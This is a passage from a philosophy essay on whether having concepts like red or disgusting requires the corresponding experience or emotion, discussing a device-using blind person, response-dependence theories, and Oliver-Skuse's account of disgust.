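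### Disagreeing about a jumper

Suppose the neighbour, who can still see, says a jumper is red. The device user points her device at it and says it isn't. They seem to disagree, and an account of their concepts should explain how.

This is a problem for the view that she lacks the concept red, because without it she couldn't deny the thought he is expressing. One reply is that she means only that her arm isn't tingling, but he could accept that and still call the jumper red. A better reply is that two people can contradict each other without using the same concept. If one person says that the morning star has a moon and another says that the evening star has none, they can't both be right. So the device user can contradict her neighbour as long as she has some concept of the property he ascribes to the jumper.

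The philosopher Michael Thau cannot give this reply. According to Umeå University's text, he thinks that the concept red requires experience but rejects Frege's way of counting concepts. If both views are right, she has no other concept of red with which to contradict her neighbour.

The two people talking about Venus might not realise that they disagree, whereas the device user and her neighbour realise it at once. Prosser would explain this by saying that speakers who take up a word from a shared language commit to a common practice of using it, and normally express the same concept with it. This favours the view that she shares her neighbour's concept, whether fully or deferentially. But someone who thinks they have different concepts can say that they both know "red" stands for the same colour whichever of them uses it. They obviously do know this, so the disagreement is only weak evidence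 against that view.

### Knowing that tomatoes are red

The device user has checked hundreds of tomatoes, so it would be absurd to tell her that she does not know they are red. Even without a device, people blind from birth share much of what sighted people know about colour. Barratt (2021) reports this in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, a study of 20 blind and 19 sighted people.

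However, knowing that tomatoes are red involves believing it, and someone who lacks the concept red can't, strictly speaking, believe that tomatoes are red. One possible reply is that we speak loosely when we report what people know. We may say that she knows that tomatoes are red if she knows that they have that colour, whichever concept she uses to think of it. Her neighbour would then know the same thing about tomatoes by thinking a different thought.

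A simpler answer is that she possesses the concept deferentially, so she knows exactly what her neighbour knows, although she doesn't fully grasp one of the concepts involved. Anyone who accepts Peacocke's condition therefore has a good reason to accept partial possession too, unless they will say that ordinary reports of what blind people know are loose or false. The problem doesn't arise on the tracking view, because she has the concept and her method is reliable.

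Her grounds still differ from her neighbour's. After years of practice, she may no longer notice herself inferring from the tingle that a thing is red. But if she found out that the factory had wired the device to respond to green things, she would withdraw every colour judgment she had made with it. The step from tingle to judgment rests on her beliefs about the device, so it is not primitively compelling for her. A sighted person normally needs no such information to judge a tomato red by looking. The two therefore know in different ways that tomatoes are red, but that alone does not show that they have different concepts.

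### Seeing red for the first time

Suppose surgeons remove the user's device and give her normal sight, and she then sees a sheet of red paper. Jackson's Mary is in much the same position when she leaves her black-and-white room. Jackson argued that because Mary knew all the physical facts and still learned what it is like to see red, there are facts that no physical theory covers. Her case also raises the narrower question of whether she has gained a new way of thinking of a colour.

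Someone who has never seen colour seems to have the concept red, because she can wonder whether a piece of paper is red, as could the woman who had seen only black, white and grey. The twelfth-century philosopher Ibn Tufail imagined a blind man who knew the colours of his town from descriptions, and claimed that if the man gained his sight, the colours would match what people had told him. Even if this is right, the man would discover that the colours he saw were the ones he had heard about, which seems to require two ways of thinking of them.

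If the device user lacked the concept red, she acquires it now. If she already had a concept of her own, she now has a second concept of the same colour and can discover that both are about the same thing, as astronomers discovered that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus. Defenders of the tracking view can say something similar, because a person can have two mental files on one property before finding out that they are about the same property.

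Her discovery is harder to reconcile with the view that she already had the concept red deferentially. On that view, we would expect her to understand an old concept better, but by Frege's test the thought that this colour is red connects two concepts. A defender can reply that "this colour" expresses a temporary concept tied to the sheet of paper. Once she learns that the colour is red, she becomes disposed to call other things red when they look the same colour, and so grasps the old concept fully.

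However, she could have made this kind of discovery without seeing. Suppose that, instead of giving her sight, someone had handed her another device that beeped at red things, without telling her what the beep meant. She could have wondered whether the things it beeped at were red, and she would have learned something from the answer. By Frege's test, she would have gained a new concept then too. So her ability to wonder whether the paper is red doesn't show that sight has taught her anything special about red.

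After the operation, she can also picture red, which no beep would have let her do. Some philosophers think that this is a new kind of thought, but Umeå University's text gives a reason to doubt this. When a sighted person pictures red and a moment later thinks about red without picturing it, it can be immediately clear to her that she is thinking about the same colour both times. If so, she can't rationally doubt that the colour is the same, and Frege's test gives no reason to count two concepts.

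Seeing may matter in a way that beeps do not because we learn what a colour is by looking at it. Johnston, in *How To Speak of The Colors*, attributes a strong version of this view to Bertrand Russell, on which seeing a canary yellow surface completely reveals the nature of canary yellow. Johnston calls this Revelation. If Revelation is true of red, the device user learns what red is by seeing the sheet of paper, and neither device could have taught her that.

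Johnston contrasts this with René Descartes's view that our visual sensations are arbitrary signs of the properties that cause them. Descartes compared these sensations to what a blind man feels when he explores surfaces with a cane. If Descartes was right, the device user is in much the same position as her neighbours, except that their device is built in. Boghossian and Velleman, who think that colour experience is systematically mistaken, would not accept Revelation either.

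Ivanov defends a more modest version of Revelation, on which perceptual experience can give us some knowledge of what colours essentially are, and a person who fully has a concept such as red can work out such facts just by thinking. For example, a sighted person can tell that orange is between red and yellow by imagining the colours. Before her operation, the device user could have known this only by learning it from someone else. A more sophisticated device might have narrowed the gap between her and sighted people by producing similar tingles for similar colours.

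Ivanov needs a view like this to answer a challenge he quotes from the philosopher John Campbell. If someone claimed that reading newspapers is the fundamental way in which we understand concepts of the world around us, the natural response would be that it is only one of many ways of using those concepts. Campbell is criticising the theory that seeing things already consists in thinking about them with concepts, but the same challenge arises for red. Unless looking at red things shows us something about red that we could not learn in other ways, it is hard to see why looking should matter more to having the concept than reading or using the device.

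### Lacking a concept and partly having it

All of this assumes that people ordinarily express a single concept with "red". Smith made a similar assumption about moral words in 1994. He thought that philosophers who analysed moral concepts differently must be wrong about concepts they shared with him. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith no longer thinks they must be wrong, because ordinary moral thinking may be more varied than he had imagined. If thinking about colour is also varied, the device user may lack one concept that people express with "red" but fully or partly have another.

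The choice between "lacks" and "partly has" still matters in some cases. Suppose that before her operation, the device user leaves her device at home and relies on the people in her village. They see a white fence through tinted windows and mistakenly call it red. If she partly has the concept red, she believes that the fence is red, and she is wrong. If she lacks the concept, she may believe only that people call the fence red, which is true. The same question arises for a person who learns from others which acts are wrong, because people may condemn an act that is not wrong.

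Semler argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that an agent does not need consciousness to have moral concepts, or even to be morally responsible. Someone who thinks moral concepts require feelings could still accept that such an agent might have these concepts in part. But having a concept in part depends on others having it fully. Suppose everyone in the village were blind from birth and wore the device, and nobody had ever seen colour. The villagers might have a word for the property that makes their arms tingle and apply it perfectly. But they could not have the concept red by relying on sighted people, because there would be none. They would have a concept of their own or, if the tracking view is right, the same concept we have. So even if the device user partly has the concept red, it may still be that nobody would have it if nobody had ever seen red.

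## If a property is defined by a response, must a thinker be able to have the response?

Many philosophers think that being red is, roughly, being disposed to look red to people with normal sight. They call such properties and concepts *response-dependent*, because they are explained in terms of the reactions of some group of people. They have offered similar accounts of the funny, the disgusting, the good and the wrong. If such an account is right, it may seem obvious that someone who cannot have the reaction cannot fully grasp the concept. On that view, the device user could not fully grasp the concept *red*, nor could a person who had never felt disgust fully grasp *disgusting*.

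This argument is too quick, because "response-dependent" can stand for three different claims:

- *The property claim:* x is F if and only if x is disposed to produce response R in subjects S under conditions C.
- *The concept claim:* to think that x is F is to think that x produces R, or that x merits R.
- *The grasp claim:* a thinker has the concept F only if she can undergo R.

The property claim describes the things that are F, and the concept claim describes what people think when they think that something is F. Only the grasp claim is about who can have that thought. The claims are easy to confuse because, as Yates points out in *Response-Dependence* (2008), most philosophers who defend the property claim state it as if it were about concepts.

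### What the property claim leaves open

*Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) discusses a simple version of the property claim for morality, on which wrongness is the disposition to produce disapproval in certain beings under certain conditions. But an "if and only if" statement does not by itself imply that a property depends on responses. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them. On either answer, an act is pious if and only if the gods love it. Similarly, square things normally look square to people, but they would be square even if they didn't. How tomatoes look to people, by contrast, arguably settles what colour they are.

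Yates explains two tests that the philosopher Crispin Wright suggested for telling such cases apart. People must be able to know that the formula is true just by reflecting on it, and the formula must describe the normal conditions informatively. The formula for "square" would be uninformative if it defined normal conditions as whatever conditions let people see shapes correctly. If it instead required the thing to be well lit and in plain view, it might still be true, but nobody could know this without evidence about human eyesight.

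We must also specify who belongs to S in the property claim. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, worries that such theories lead to relativism, because other rational creatures, and even some humans, might not share our emotions. Simon Blackburn wrote that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, that would only mean everyone had deteriorated. The usual remedy is to define S as people as they actually are, so that later changes in their feelings don't affect what has the property.

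Peter Railton objected to this remedy with a story about a future in which people reproduce by cloning and no longer care about biological kinship. Ed shares a taxi with Ethan, from whom he was cloned, and a third passenger, Bill. Neither Ed nor Ethan knows that they are related, and Ed would get more out of talking to Bill. But if our present feelings about kinship determine what is better for Ed, it would be better for him to talk to Ethan. Whoever is right, the answer depends on the people in S, and someone can think about the question without being one of them.

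Some philosophers state the property claim as an identity. Byrne and Hilbert, in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, consider the theory that the property green is the disposition to look green to certain perceivers in certain conditions. They doubt that anyone could establish this by reflection, but they defend it against Boghossian and Velleman's objection that a tomato would then have to look disposed to look disposed to look red, and so on endlessly. If redness is the disposition to look red, a person who sees the tomato's redness sees that disposition, whether or not she sees it *as* a disposition, just as someone who sees the morning star sees the evening star, whatever she takes it to be. Each further step in the regress only describes the same property at greater length, so she doesn't have to see anything more.

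So the property claim can be true while the concept claim is false, and the reverse is also possible. In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Michael Smith notes that a philosopher can analyse the thought that an act is right in terms of a favourable attitude towards it and still hold that no act is right.

### Someone who never itches

Suppose a chemist whose nerves prevent her from itching works for a company that makes itching powder. The property claim is true of itching powder, since a powder is itching powder if and only if it is disposed to make ordinary people itch when it touches their skin. The concept claim is also very plausible, because to think that something is itching powder is to think that it makes people itch.

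The chemist has no trouble thinking about itching powder. She tests each batch on volunteers, records how soon they start scratching, and works out what went wrong when they don't. If her manager says that a yellow powder is itching powder, she can disagree and be right. In this case the property claim and the concept claim are true and the grasp claim is false, so the first two claims do not entail the third.

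A thinker probably doesn't need to be able to undergo a response to have the concept of it. A neurologist who has never had a migraine can wonder whether her patient has one, and may know far more about migraines than the patient does. This casts doubt on the objection that someone who can't itch doesn't really know what an itch is, and so doesn't really know what itching powder is. The objection assumes that nobody has the concept of a response unless they can undergo it. Hume would have been sympathetic to that assumption, because he held that simple ideas are copies of impressions.

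The neurologist may lack one way of thinking about migraines, as Nordby may have lacked one way of thinking about colours. A defender of the grasp claim could say that to think of something as itching powder, a person must think of itches the way people who have had them do. This would exclude the chemist, but it would also assume what the argument was supposed to prove.

### If "disgusting" means "merits disgust"

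To count as itching powder, a powder only has to cause itching. Evaluative concepts seem different, because people can respond wrongly. Chocolate in the shape of dog mess disgusts many people, although they may agree that it is perfectly good chocolate. A nurse who no longer reacts to the smell of infected wounds may still think the smell is disgusting. Many philosophers therefore say that disgusting things *merit* disgust, whether or not they cause it. Koons notes that response-based theories of morality also come in two versions, one on which a wrong act would cause a certain emotional response and one on which it would merit that response.

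Suppose "disgusting" simply means "merits disgust". Someone could still have the concept without ever having felt disgust. She could learn from other people that disgust makes them recoil from things and refuse to touch or eat them, and that rotting meat merits this response because it contaminates whatever it touches. If she then judges that the contents of a forgotten lunchbox merit disgust, she has judged that they are disgusting, because on this definition the two judgments are the same. Oliver-Skuse, who thinks that some evaluative concepts do require emotions, credits the point to a reviewer in a note to his 2018 paper.

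She might be bad at telling what merits disgust, but this would not show that she lacks the concept, because people who are often wrong about what merits disgust still have thoughts about it.

If "disgusting" simply means "merits disgust", someone who doesn't feel disgust can still have the concept disgusting, because she can learn the concept disgust by watching and asking others. A philosopher who thinks that having the concept disgusting requires feeling disgust should therefore reject this definition. Peacocke's account of red is a better model. On that account, a sighted person judges that a tomato is red because of her red′ experience, but her judgment is about the tomato, not the experience.

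### Johnston, Lewis and Wedgwood

According to Yates, Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989 for concepts that show "a conceptual dependence on or interdependence with concepts of our responses" in certain conditions. Because this definition mentions concepts of responses, it does not exclude the chemist, who has the concept of an itch.

Johnston's later paper on colour gave a more precise definition. It called the concept of a property F *response-dispositional* if we can know a priori that F is a disposition to produce a response R in subjects S under conditions C, and if R, S and C meet four requirements. R must essentially involve a mental process, which rules out sweating and digesting. S must be some subject or group of subjects, and C must be conditions in which they can respond in that way. Finally, the descriptions of R, S and C must not be trivial, as they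 would be if S were defined as whoever can detect F. The definition does not require the person who has the concept to belong to S.

Johnston did think that having a response can teach us a great deal. He once felt sick after eating an apricot on a rough sea crossing. Because he took his nausea to be an effect of the apricot's power to nauseate him at sea, he thought he knew the whole nature of that power, although he knew nothing about the chemistry behind it. This suggests that the experience can be enough for such knowledge, but not that it is necessary. A passenger who didn't feel sick could also have known that the apricot had that power by seeing its effect on him.

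David Lewis gave a similar account of value at the 1989 symposium. His paper, *Dispositional theories of value* (reprinted as Lewis 2009), roughly defines values as what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible *imaginative acquaintance* with it. To find out whether a quiet life is a value, a person should imagine living one as vividly and thoroughly as she can, and see whether she wants to want it.

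Someone who never desired to desire anything could not use this method. But imaginative acquaintance is one of the conditions C under which a response counts, and Lewis did not require it for having the concept. People often wonder whether something is a value before they have imagined it fully, so he could hardly have required it. The "we" in his definition is harder for such a person to deal with. She could work out what other people would value, and so what is a value for them, but it is less clear what she would mean if she called something a value herself.

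Yates explains that theories like Lewis's appeal to philosophers who think that moral judgments are beliefs but are also necessarily connected with desire. That connection must allow for exceptions. In his part of the symposium, Smith quotes Michael Stocker's observation that tired, ill or despairing people may see all the good they could do and feel no desire to do it. Smith concludes that a person who judges an action desirable either has some motivation to do it or is irrational. People in despair evidently keep their evaluative concepts, but they have lost a response that they could have at other times. Their case therefore doesn't test whether someone who could never have the response would have those concepts.

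Ralph Wedgwood argued in 1998 that earlier accounts of response-dependence, including those of Johnston and Pettit, had not captured the sense in which colours and values seem less objective than shapes. He proposed that a property is response-dependent if its relation to a response is part of its essence, meaning what it is to be that property. As Yates notes, Wedgwood did not require such properties to be dispositions. His account allows people who cannot have the response to think about the property, because people can think about a property without knowing its essence. For example, people thought about water for thousands of years before anyone discovered that it is H₂O.

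### Pettit on responding without thinking about responses

Pettit (2003), in *Looks as Powers*, accepts that the red things are exactly those that would look red to people with normal sight if nothing interfered. He thinks people can know this by reflecting on how they use the word "red". But he says it would be crazy to suppose that everyone with the concept red must first have the concept of a red sensation. Ordinary people see red things and point at them. Redness catches their attention by making things look red, and they respond to the look without needing to think about it.

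Pettit therefore rejects the concept claim. He also assumes that redness is the feature of a surface that makes it look red, such as the way it reflects light, rather than its disposition to look red. The encyclopedia entry *Response-Dependence Theories* recommends a theory of this kind to anyone who wants to accept response-dependence with little change to common sense, because it treats the concept red as special but can still treat redness as a real property of things.

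Although Pettit rejects the concept claim, his account comes closer to the grasp claim than Johnston's or Lewis's do. As Yates describes it, a learner is at first disposed to call things red when, and only when, they seem red to her. She then learns to hold back when people disagree, and to discount the conditions that usually cause disagreement, such as strange lighting. Someone who has never seen colour cannot begin this way, because nothing has ever seemed red to her.

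Someone who has never seen colour may still be able to have the concept of red. Pettit lists the facts that anyone must pick up in learning to use the word "red". These include that people find out what is red by observing it or by relying on others who have, that observation is usually reliable, and that coloured glasses and colour blindness can interfere with it. Someone who has never seen colour can know all of this. On Pettit's account she depends on people who can see red, but she may not need to see it herself.

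Pettit also thinks that looking red involves less than many philosophers suppose. On his view, an object looks red to someone if it manifestly enables her to contrast it with other things, classify it and anticipate how she could identify it in other conditions. He denies that looking red involves an additional felt quality, partly because he thinks such a quality could not be physical. If he is right, it is harder to say what the device user is missing, because her tingle already gives her some of these abilities.

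### Wiggins on properties and responses that come in pairs

In 1987, David Wiggins proposed that some properties and responses come in pairs, such as the funny and amusement. We explain what it is to be funny by mentioning amusement, but we can't fully explain amusement without mentioning the funny, because being amused by something involves finding it funny. Laughter alone doesn't identify amusement, since people also laugh when they are tickled. Wiggins thought that people refine the property and the response together, for instance by arguing about which jokes are really funny and learning to enjoy better ones.

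A circular account like this can still be informative since, as Yates observes, it may show how two concepts are related without reducing either to the other. But it is a problem for someone who has never been amused and hopes to learn first what amusement is and then what merits it, because she would need the concept "funny" before she could complete the first step. If disgust and the disgusting are related in the same way, the person with the lunchbox has the same problem.

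This still does not show that she must be able to feel amused. People can learn two concepts together, as children presumably learn "buy" and "sell", and she might learn "funny" and "amusement" together from people who laugh at jokes. Wiggins's account suggests that she would find it hard to join in when they argued about a new kind of joke. Showing that she could not have the concepts at all would take a further argument that only someone who can be amused can learn them.

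### Denham on borrowed concepts

Alison Denham did require the relevant experiences. In *Metaphor and Moral Experience* (2000), she argued that the moral facts are fixed by the judgments of ideal people who are fully informed and can imagine other people's experiences from the inside. McGonigal (2005), in *Moral Facts and Suitably Informed Subjects*, describes four further conditions she set for taking part in a moral discussion that can state facts. Participants must be persons who can have "phenomenal experiences relevant to moral judgement", share the relevant concepts, agree about clear cases, and care about judging truly. Someone who could not have the experiences would be excluded, but only because Denham added this condition to her account of what the moral facts are.

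Denham also thought that some moral judgments are direct. A person can see a rabbit in a cartoon without working out from the lines that it is a rabbit, and can similarly see that an act is cruel. Denham held that someone who can never judge directly either lacks moral concepts or uses them *parasitically*, by relying on people who can. She compared him to a person blind from birth who uses colour words. But he falls short here because he has to infer his moral judgments, and a person might conceivably make them directly and feel nothing.

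McGonigal replies that people can rely on others for a concept only if those others exist. Denham also held that none of us is ever fully informed, and that when we make a moral judgment we are trying to work out what a fully informed person would think. McGonigal argues that, on her view, we are all relying on people who do not exist, which is impossible. Suppose Martians had an extra sense. To learn which things they detected with it, we would have to spend time with a Martian who could point out examples and correct our mistakes. If there were no Martians, asking what one would say would not help. McGonigal concludes that, by Denham's own standards, nobody has moral concepts.

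McGonigal considers the reply that some people may be in ideal conditions, although nobody can know who they are. He thinks this would force Denham to give up her view that someone is always mistaken in a moral disagreement. She might do better to say that ordinary people often judge directly, without being fully informed. Someone who sees a boy kick a dog doesn't usually consult an imaginary judge before deciding that the act is cruel.

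Even if this saves Denham's theory, McGonigal's argument matters for anyone who hopes to borrow a concept from people who have the response. He says we can't borrow it from merely possible people, because we can describe them only as people who would judge that things are F, which requires already having the concept F. This is convincing when the response can't be described any other way, as Wiggins thought was true of amusement. It is less convincing for itching, because if no creature had ever itched, a chemist could still imagine animals with an irritating sensation that made them scratch, and wonder which powders would cause it.

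Disgust seems to fall between the two. We can describe nausea and recoiling without using the concept disgusting, but people also feel nausea when seasick and recoil when frightened. It is harder to say what makes a reaction disgust without mentioning that the person finds something disgusting.

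## Can an emotion be part of what it takes to have the concept disgusting?

In "Not quite neo-sentimentalism" (*Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, 2018), Tristram Oliver-Skuse argued that disgust can be part of what it takes to have the concept disgusting. He adopted Peacocke's account of concepts and gave disgust the role that the experience of seeing red has in it. On his view, someone fully has the concept disgusting only if she is ready to believe that something is disgusting on the basis of her disgust at it.

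Neo-sentimentalists explain values through the emotions that are appropriate to them. *Value and emotions*, a handbook chapter, gives a typical formula, on which something is admirable if and only if it is appropriate to feel admiration in response to it. Some philosophers go further and say that thinking something disgusting is the same as thinking that it merits disgust. Oliver-Skuse rejects this further claim, as he must if having the concept requires being ready to respond to one's own disgust.

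### Why "disgusting" may not mean "merits disgust"

Suppose a tyrant serves his guests an excellent stew and threatens to shoot anyone who isn't disgusted by it. The guests have a good reason to feel disgust, but the stew is not disgusting. A nurse can also have a reason not to feel disgust at a disgusting wound, because the reaction would humiliate the patient. Philosophers call this the *wrong-kind-of-reason problem*. *Emotional Experience, Imagination, and Our Understanding of Evaluative Concepts* (Blaiklock 2023) illustrates it with a racist joke, which may be funny even though it would be inappropriate to be amused.

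A natural repair is to say that a thing merits disgust only if disgust would be *fitting*, and that the tyrant's threat has no bearing on that. We then need to know which reasons do have a bearing. The definition becomes circular if we answer that they are the reasons for thinking the thing disgusting. Wiggins's account of the funny was also circular but still informative. The circularity is a more serious problem here, because the definition was supposed to explain what it is to think a thing disgusting, and we now need that thought in order to apply the definition.

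A neo-sentimentalist could avoid the circle by leaving "fitting" unexplained, but the definition would still have to pass Frege's test. If "disgusting" and "merits disgust" expressed the same concept, nobody could learn anything from the thought that disgusting things merit disgust. Yet a person might be sure that slugs are disgusting and still wonder whether they merit disgust, perhaps because she suspects that disgust is a relic of evolution and that nothing merits it. By Frege's test, the two expressions therefore express different concepts.

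This argument depends on the test, which may distinguish concepts too finely. A defender of the identity can say that the woman with the slugs has not thought hard enough. But the definition leaves "fitting" unexplained, and competent people can doubt it, so it is much less helpful than it first seemed.

### From the belief to the emotion

Even if the two concepts differ, having one might require a readiness to move between them. Oliver-Skuse considers two directions. Under an *affective output condition*, which starts from the evaluative belief, anyone who believes that a blocked drain is disgusting must find it compelling to feel disgust at the drain or to believe that it merits disgust.

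Moods are a problem for the view that having the concept disgusting requires feeling disgust. Someone who is depressed or exhausted may believe that a drain is disgusting and feel nothing. On this view, she would lose the concept on a bad day and regain it when her mood improved, even though her opinion of the drain had not changed.

A defender could borrow Peacocke's reply about dispositions and say that the depressed person's low mood only suppresses her disgust. This works for depression, but in many cases nothing is suppressing the emotion. Zagzebski (2003), in *Emotion and Moral Judgment*, points out that people often need to call someone pitiful without feeling pity, because they are discussing someone they have only heard about or who lived in the past. She sees nothing abnormal in this. A historian in a good mood can also believe that medieval sewers were disgusting without feeling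 any disgust.

The historian may still believe that the sewers merited disgust, so perhaps the condition should require only that belief. Oliver-Skuse argues against this version using evidence that the philosopher Shaun Nichols discussed in *Sentimental Rules* (2004). Nichols combined results from two kinds of experiment. In one, researchers describe misdeeds to small children, such as hitting another child or breaking a nursery rule, and ask whether the act would still be wrong if no rule forbade it. Children of three or four tend to say that hitting would still be wrong. In the other, researchers tell children a story about a child who gets what he wants by doing something wrong, such as stealing sweets, and ask how he feels. Four-year-olds mostly say he feels pleased, while eight-year-olds mostly say he feels bad. Nichols concluded that children judge acts to be wrong years before they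 understand guilt well enough to judge that an act merits it.

The evidence is not very direct, because a child could expect the thief to be cheerful and still think that he ought not to be. The experiments also concern guilt rather than disgust, which a child may understand earlier. Still, a three-year-old who calls her dinner disgusting probably has no view about which emotions it merits.

Oliver-Skuse's example of Emily is also a problem for a combined version that accepts either response. On that version, the child qualifies by feeling disgust and the exhausted adult by believing that the drain merits it. Emily is a stoic who thinks that no emotion is ever merited, so she does not believe that the drain merits disgust, and if she has trained herself well she does not feel any. But she can still tell that the drain is disgusting, and it would be strange to say that she has lost the concept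 because of her philosophy.

### From the emotion to the belief

Oliver-Skuse instead prefers an *affective input condition*, which goes from the emotion to the belief. To have the concept, someone who feels disgust at something must find it primitively compelling, that is, compelling without inference or further support, to believe that the thing is disgusting. This is closer to Peacocke's account of red, in which the judgment follows the experience.

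The change of direction deals with most of the earlier cases. The historian's lack of feeling about the sewers doesn't matter, because the condition doesn't require anything to follow from his belief. The child needs to feel disgust but doesn't need an opinion about what merits it. Emily can also qualify, provided that when disgust does overcome her, she is drawn to believe that the thing is disgusting.

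People who feel disgust at chocolate in the shape of dog mess do not usually conclude that the chocolate is disgusting. This is consistent with the condition, because a person can find the step from feeling disgust to judging something disgusting compelling and still not take it. Similarly, two lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are the same length. But the condition probably needs a restriction like Peacocke's, which required a response only from a thinker who takes conditions to be normal. Someone recovering from food poisoning, for example, may feel disgust at everything on the menu and rightly ignore it.

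Normal conditions are much harder to specify for disgust than for colour. Daylight and healthy eyes are enough for judging the colour of a tomato. With wounds, it is unclear whether we should rely on the reaction of a medical student on her first day or that of a surgeon who has stopped noticing them. If we define normal conditions as those in which people are disgusted by the things that really are disgusting, the restriction to normal conditions becomes trivial.

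Oliver-Skuse explains the phrase "primitively compelling" with the case of Frank. When something disgusts Frank, he believes that it is disgusting, but only because he thinks his disgust is a reliable sign of which things are disgusting, much as a driver relies on a fuel gauge. Oliver-Skuse says that Frank does not fully grasp the concept disgusting, because he still needs evidence to settle what his disgust has to do with a thing's being disgusting.

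Frank resembles the device user, who trusts the tingle in her arm. He may be right every time, and he can presumably think with the concept by relying on people who grasp it fully. His case is in one way more striking than hers, because he has the same experience as other people. If Oliver-Skuse is right, feeling disgust is not enough to have the concept, and a reaction predictor that feels nothing would seem even further from having it than Frank is.

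But suppose Frank used to trust his disgust as everyone else does, until a philosophy book persuaded him that nobody should trust an emotion without checking how reliable it has been. He now accepts the step from disgust to belief only because his own disgust has been reliable. It seems unfair to say that he stopped understanding "disgusting" when he read the book. Oliver-Skuse could reply that Frank still feels the old pull towards the belief and has only added a justification. That is plausible for Frank, but on Oliver-Skuse's view someone who never felt the pull would still lack the concept.

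### Do people take their emotions at face value?

The input condition would be a poor account of our concept if most people were like Frank. Philosophers of emotion disagree about whether they are. Sabine Döring compares emotions with perceptions. When a stick looks bent, a person normally believes that it is bent unless she has reason to doubt it, such as knowing that the stick is half under water. Döring thinks that people endorse their emotions by default in the same way. If a remark makes someone indignant, she takes it to be unfair until she has reason to think otherwise.

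Michael Brady, in *Emotional Insight* (2013), thinks that emotions work differently from visual experiences. On his view, fear draws attention to a possible danger and sets off a search for independent reasons to believe that the danger is real. Someone who is woken by a noise and feels afraid usually listens and looks around to find out whether she is in danger, rather than simply believing that she is. We can also ask a frightened person why she is afraid and expect her to mention the dog's teeth, whereas it would be odd to ask for her reasons for having a visual experience of a dog.

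If Brady is right about emotions in general, the step from disgust to belief needs something else to support it, so it is not primitively compelling. Almost nobody would then meet the input condition, which would be a good reason to reject that condition. Oliver-Skuse therefore needs something like Döring's view.

Brady's argument is most convincing for fear, where a mistake can have serious consequences and where, as Blaiklock notes, phobias make the feeling unreliable. By contrast, someone who smells sour milk and recoils doesn't normally look for independent evidence that the smell is disgusting, and it isn't clear what such evidence would be. People do sometimes check their disgust, for instance by trying a foreign dish that looks unpleasant, but this doesn't show that judgments of disgust always need support, just as looking twice at a coloured thing in a dim shop doesn't show that colour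 judgments always do. Döring's description could be right about disgust even if Brady's is right about fear, in which case the input condition would hold for some evaluative concepts and not others.

### Irene on the ice

Peter Goldie had earlier used fear to argue that emotional experience changes a person's understanding of a value. In a 2002 paper, which Blaiklock examines at length, he imagined Irene, an ice scientist whose upbringing was so sheltered that she has never felt fear. She knows all the ways ice can kill people and knows that dangerous things merit fear. Then one day, out on the ice, she feels afraid for the first time. Goldie claimed that her fear gives her a new understanding of the danger and doesn't merely add a feeling to her old thought. He compared the change to suddenly seeing a hidden shape in a drawing.

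Irene is a counterpart of Jackson's Mary, but Blaiklock argues that Irene gains less from her new experience. Mary can now identify red things by looking at them and will rarely need her instruments. Irene may find that fear helps her to notice dangers, but she would be unwise to stop using what she knows about ice. Blaiklock also doubts that Irene's thought about danger has really changed. She already thought that the ice merited fear and knew that fear feels like something, and now she knows what it feels like. If fear had felt the way shame does, Goldie's story would have worked just as well, so the particular feeling of fear seems to contribute little to her idea of danger.

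Brady offered another argument for the same conclusion. If thinking of something as dangerous is thinking of it as meriting fear, and fear involves a characteristic feeling, then a full or adequate grasp of the concept, he suggested, would seem to require having had that feeling. Blaiklock replies that "full" and "adequate" are very different standards, because Irene might understand danger quite well without understanding it fully. The argument also assumes the kind of identity that Oliver-Skuse rejects, and it assumes that a person must have had a response to grasp the concept of it. The example of the neurologist who has never had a migraine makes the second assumption hard to accept.

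Whether Irene meets an input condition for dangerous would depend on how she responds to her fear. If she is afraid and simply finds it compelling to believe that the ice is dangerous, she meets the condition. She may even have met it before she left the shore, if she was already disposed to respond to fear in that way, like the surgically altered Mary in the case of red. But if Irene remembers from her reading that fear often accompanies danger, and concludes that the ice is probably dangerous, she is in Frank's position, and her first experience of fear would not have improved her grasp of the concept. So having felt the emotion is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting the input condition.

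Oliver-Skuse's condition does seem to require the ability to feel disgust. If it were only a bare "if", someone who could never feel disgust would meet it trivially, since she would never feel disgust without forming the belief. Oliver-Skuse must mean that the thinker is disposed to move from disgust to the belief, and it is hard to see how someone could have that disposition if nothing could ever disgust her.

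Blaiklock thinks that requiring one particular emotion for each concept is too strict. He argues that someone who has never grieved can draw on other emotions she has felt to imagine losing a person she loves, and can come to understand why grief would be appropriate. He thinks she does need some emotional experience, though he allows that a person with none might apply evaluative concepts correctly, with what he calls a theoretical understanding. If he is right, someone who has felt fear and shame but never disgust might understand the concept disgusting very well. Oliver-Skuse can agree that she understands a great deal and say that she still doesn't meet every part of the condition. He would then need to explain why the missing part matters so much.

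### Rude, nauseating and disgusting

The input condition treats the emotion and the belief as separate, but Zagzebski thinks they are more closely connected. She thinks that seeing someone as pitiful is part of pitying them, not an earlier step to which pity is a response, and that nobody can see someone that way without feeling pity. She calls pitiful and rude *thick affective concepts*, meaning that they have a cognitive side and a feeling side that cannot be separated.

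Zagzebski contrasts the concept rude with the concept nauseating. Whatever makes a person feel nauseated is nauseating to her, and she can't be mistaken about that. But she can take offence at a remark that isn't rude, or fail to take offence at one that is. Nausea has a cause but isn't about anything, whereas a person who finds a remark rude is offended *at* something in it. Zagzebski argues that we can't fully describe what that person is offended at without mentioning offence. A remark might express disdain and also happen to cause offence without anyone seeing it as rude.

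Zagzebski compares these concepts with colour concepts because she thinks a person can grasp either kind only if she is, or has been, in a state that is more than cognitive. Someone can judge calmly that a stranger is pitiful, just as she can tell from its shape that a road sign is red when it is too dark to see the colour. Zagzebski calls this *thinning* the judgment. However, she conjectures that the person could not understand the judgment without a memory trace of the feeling or sensation. This condition is stricter than Oliver-Skuse's, because it excludes a person who has the right disposition but has not yet had occasion to feel pity. Zagzebski appeals to Hume, and her conjecture has the same weakness as his rule about simple ideas. It is plausible for colours, but she gives little evidence that it also holds for emotions.

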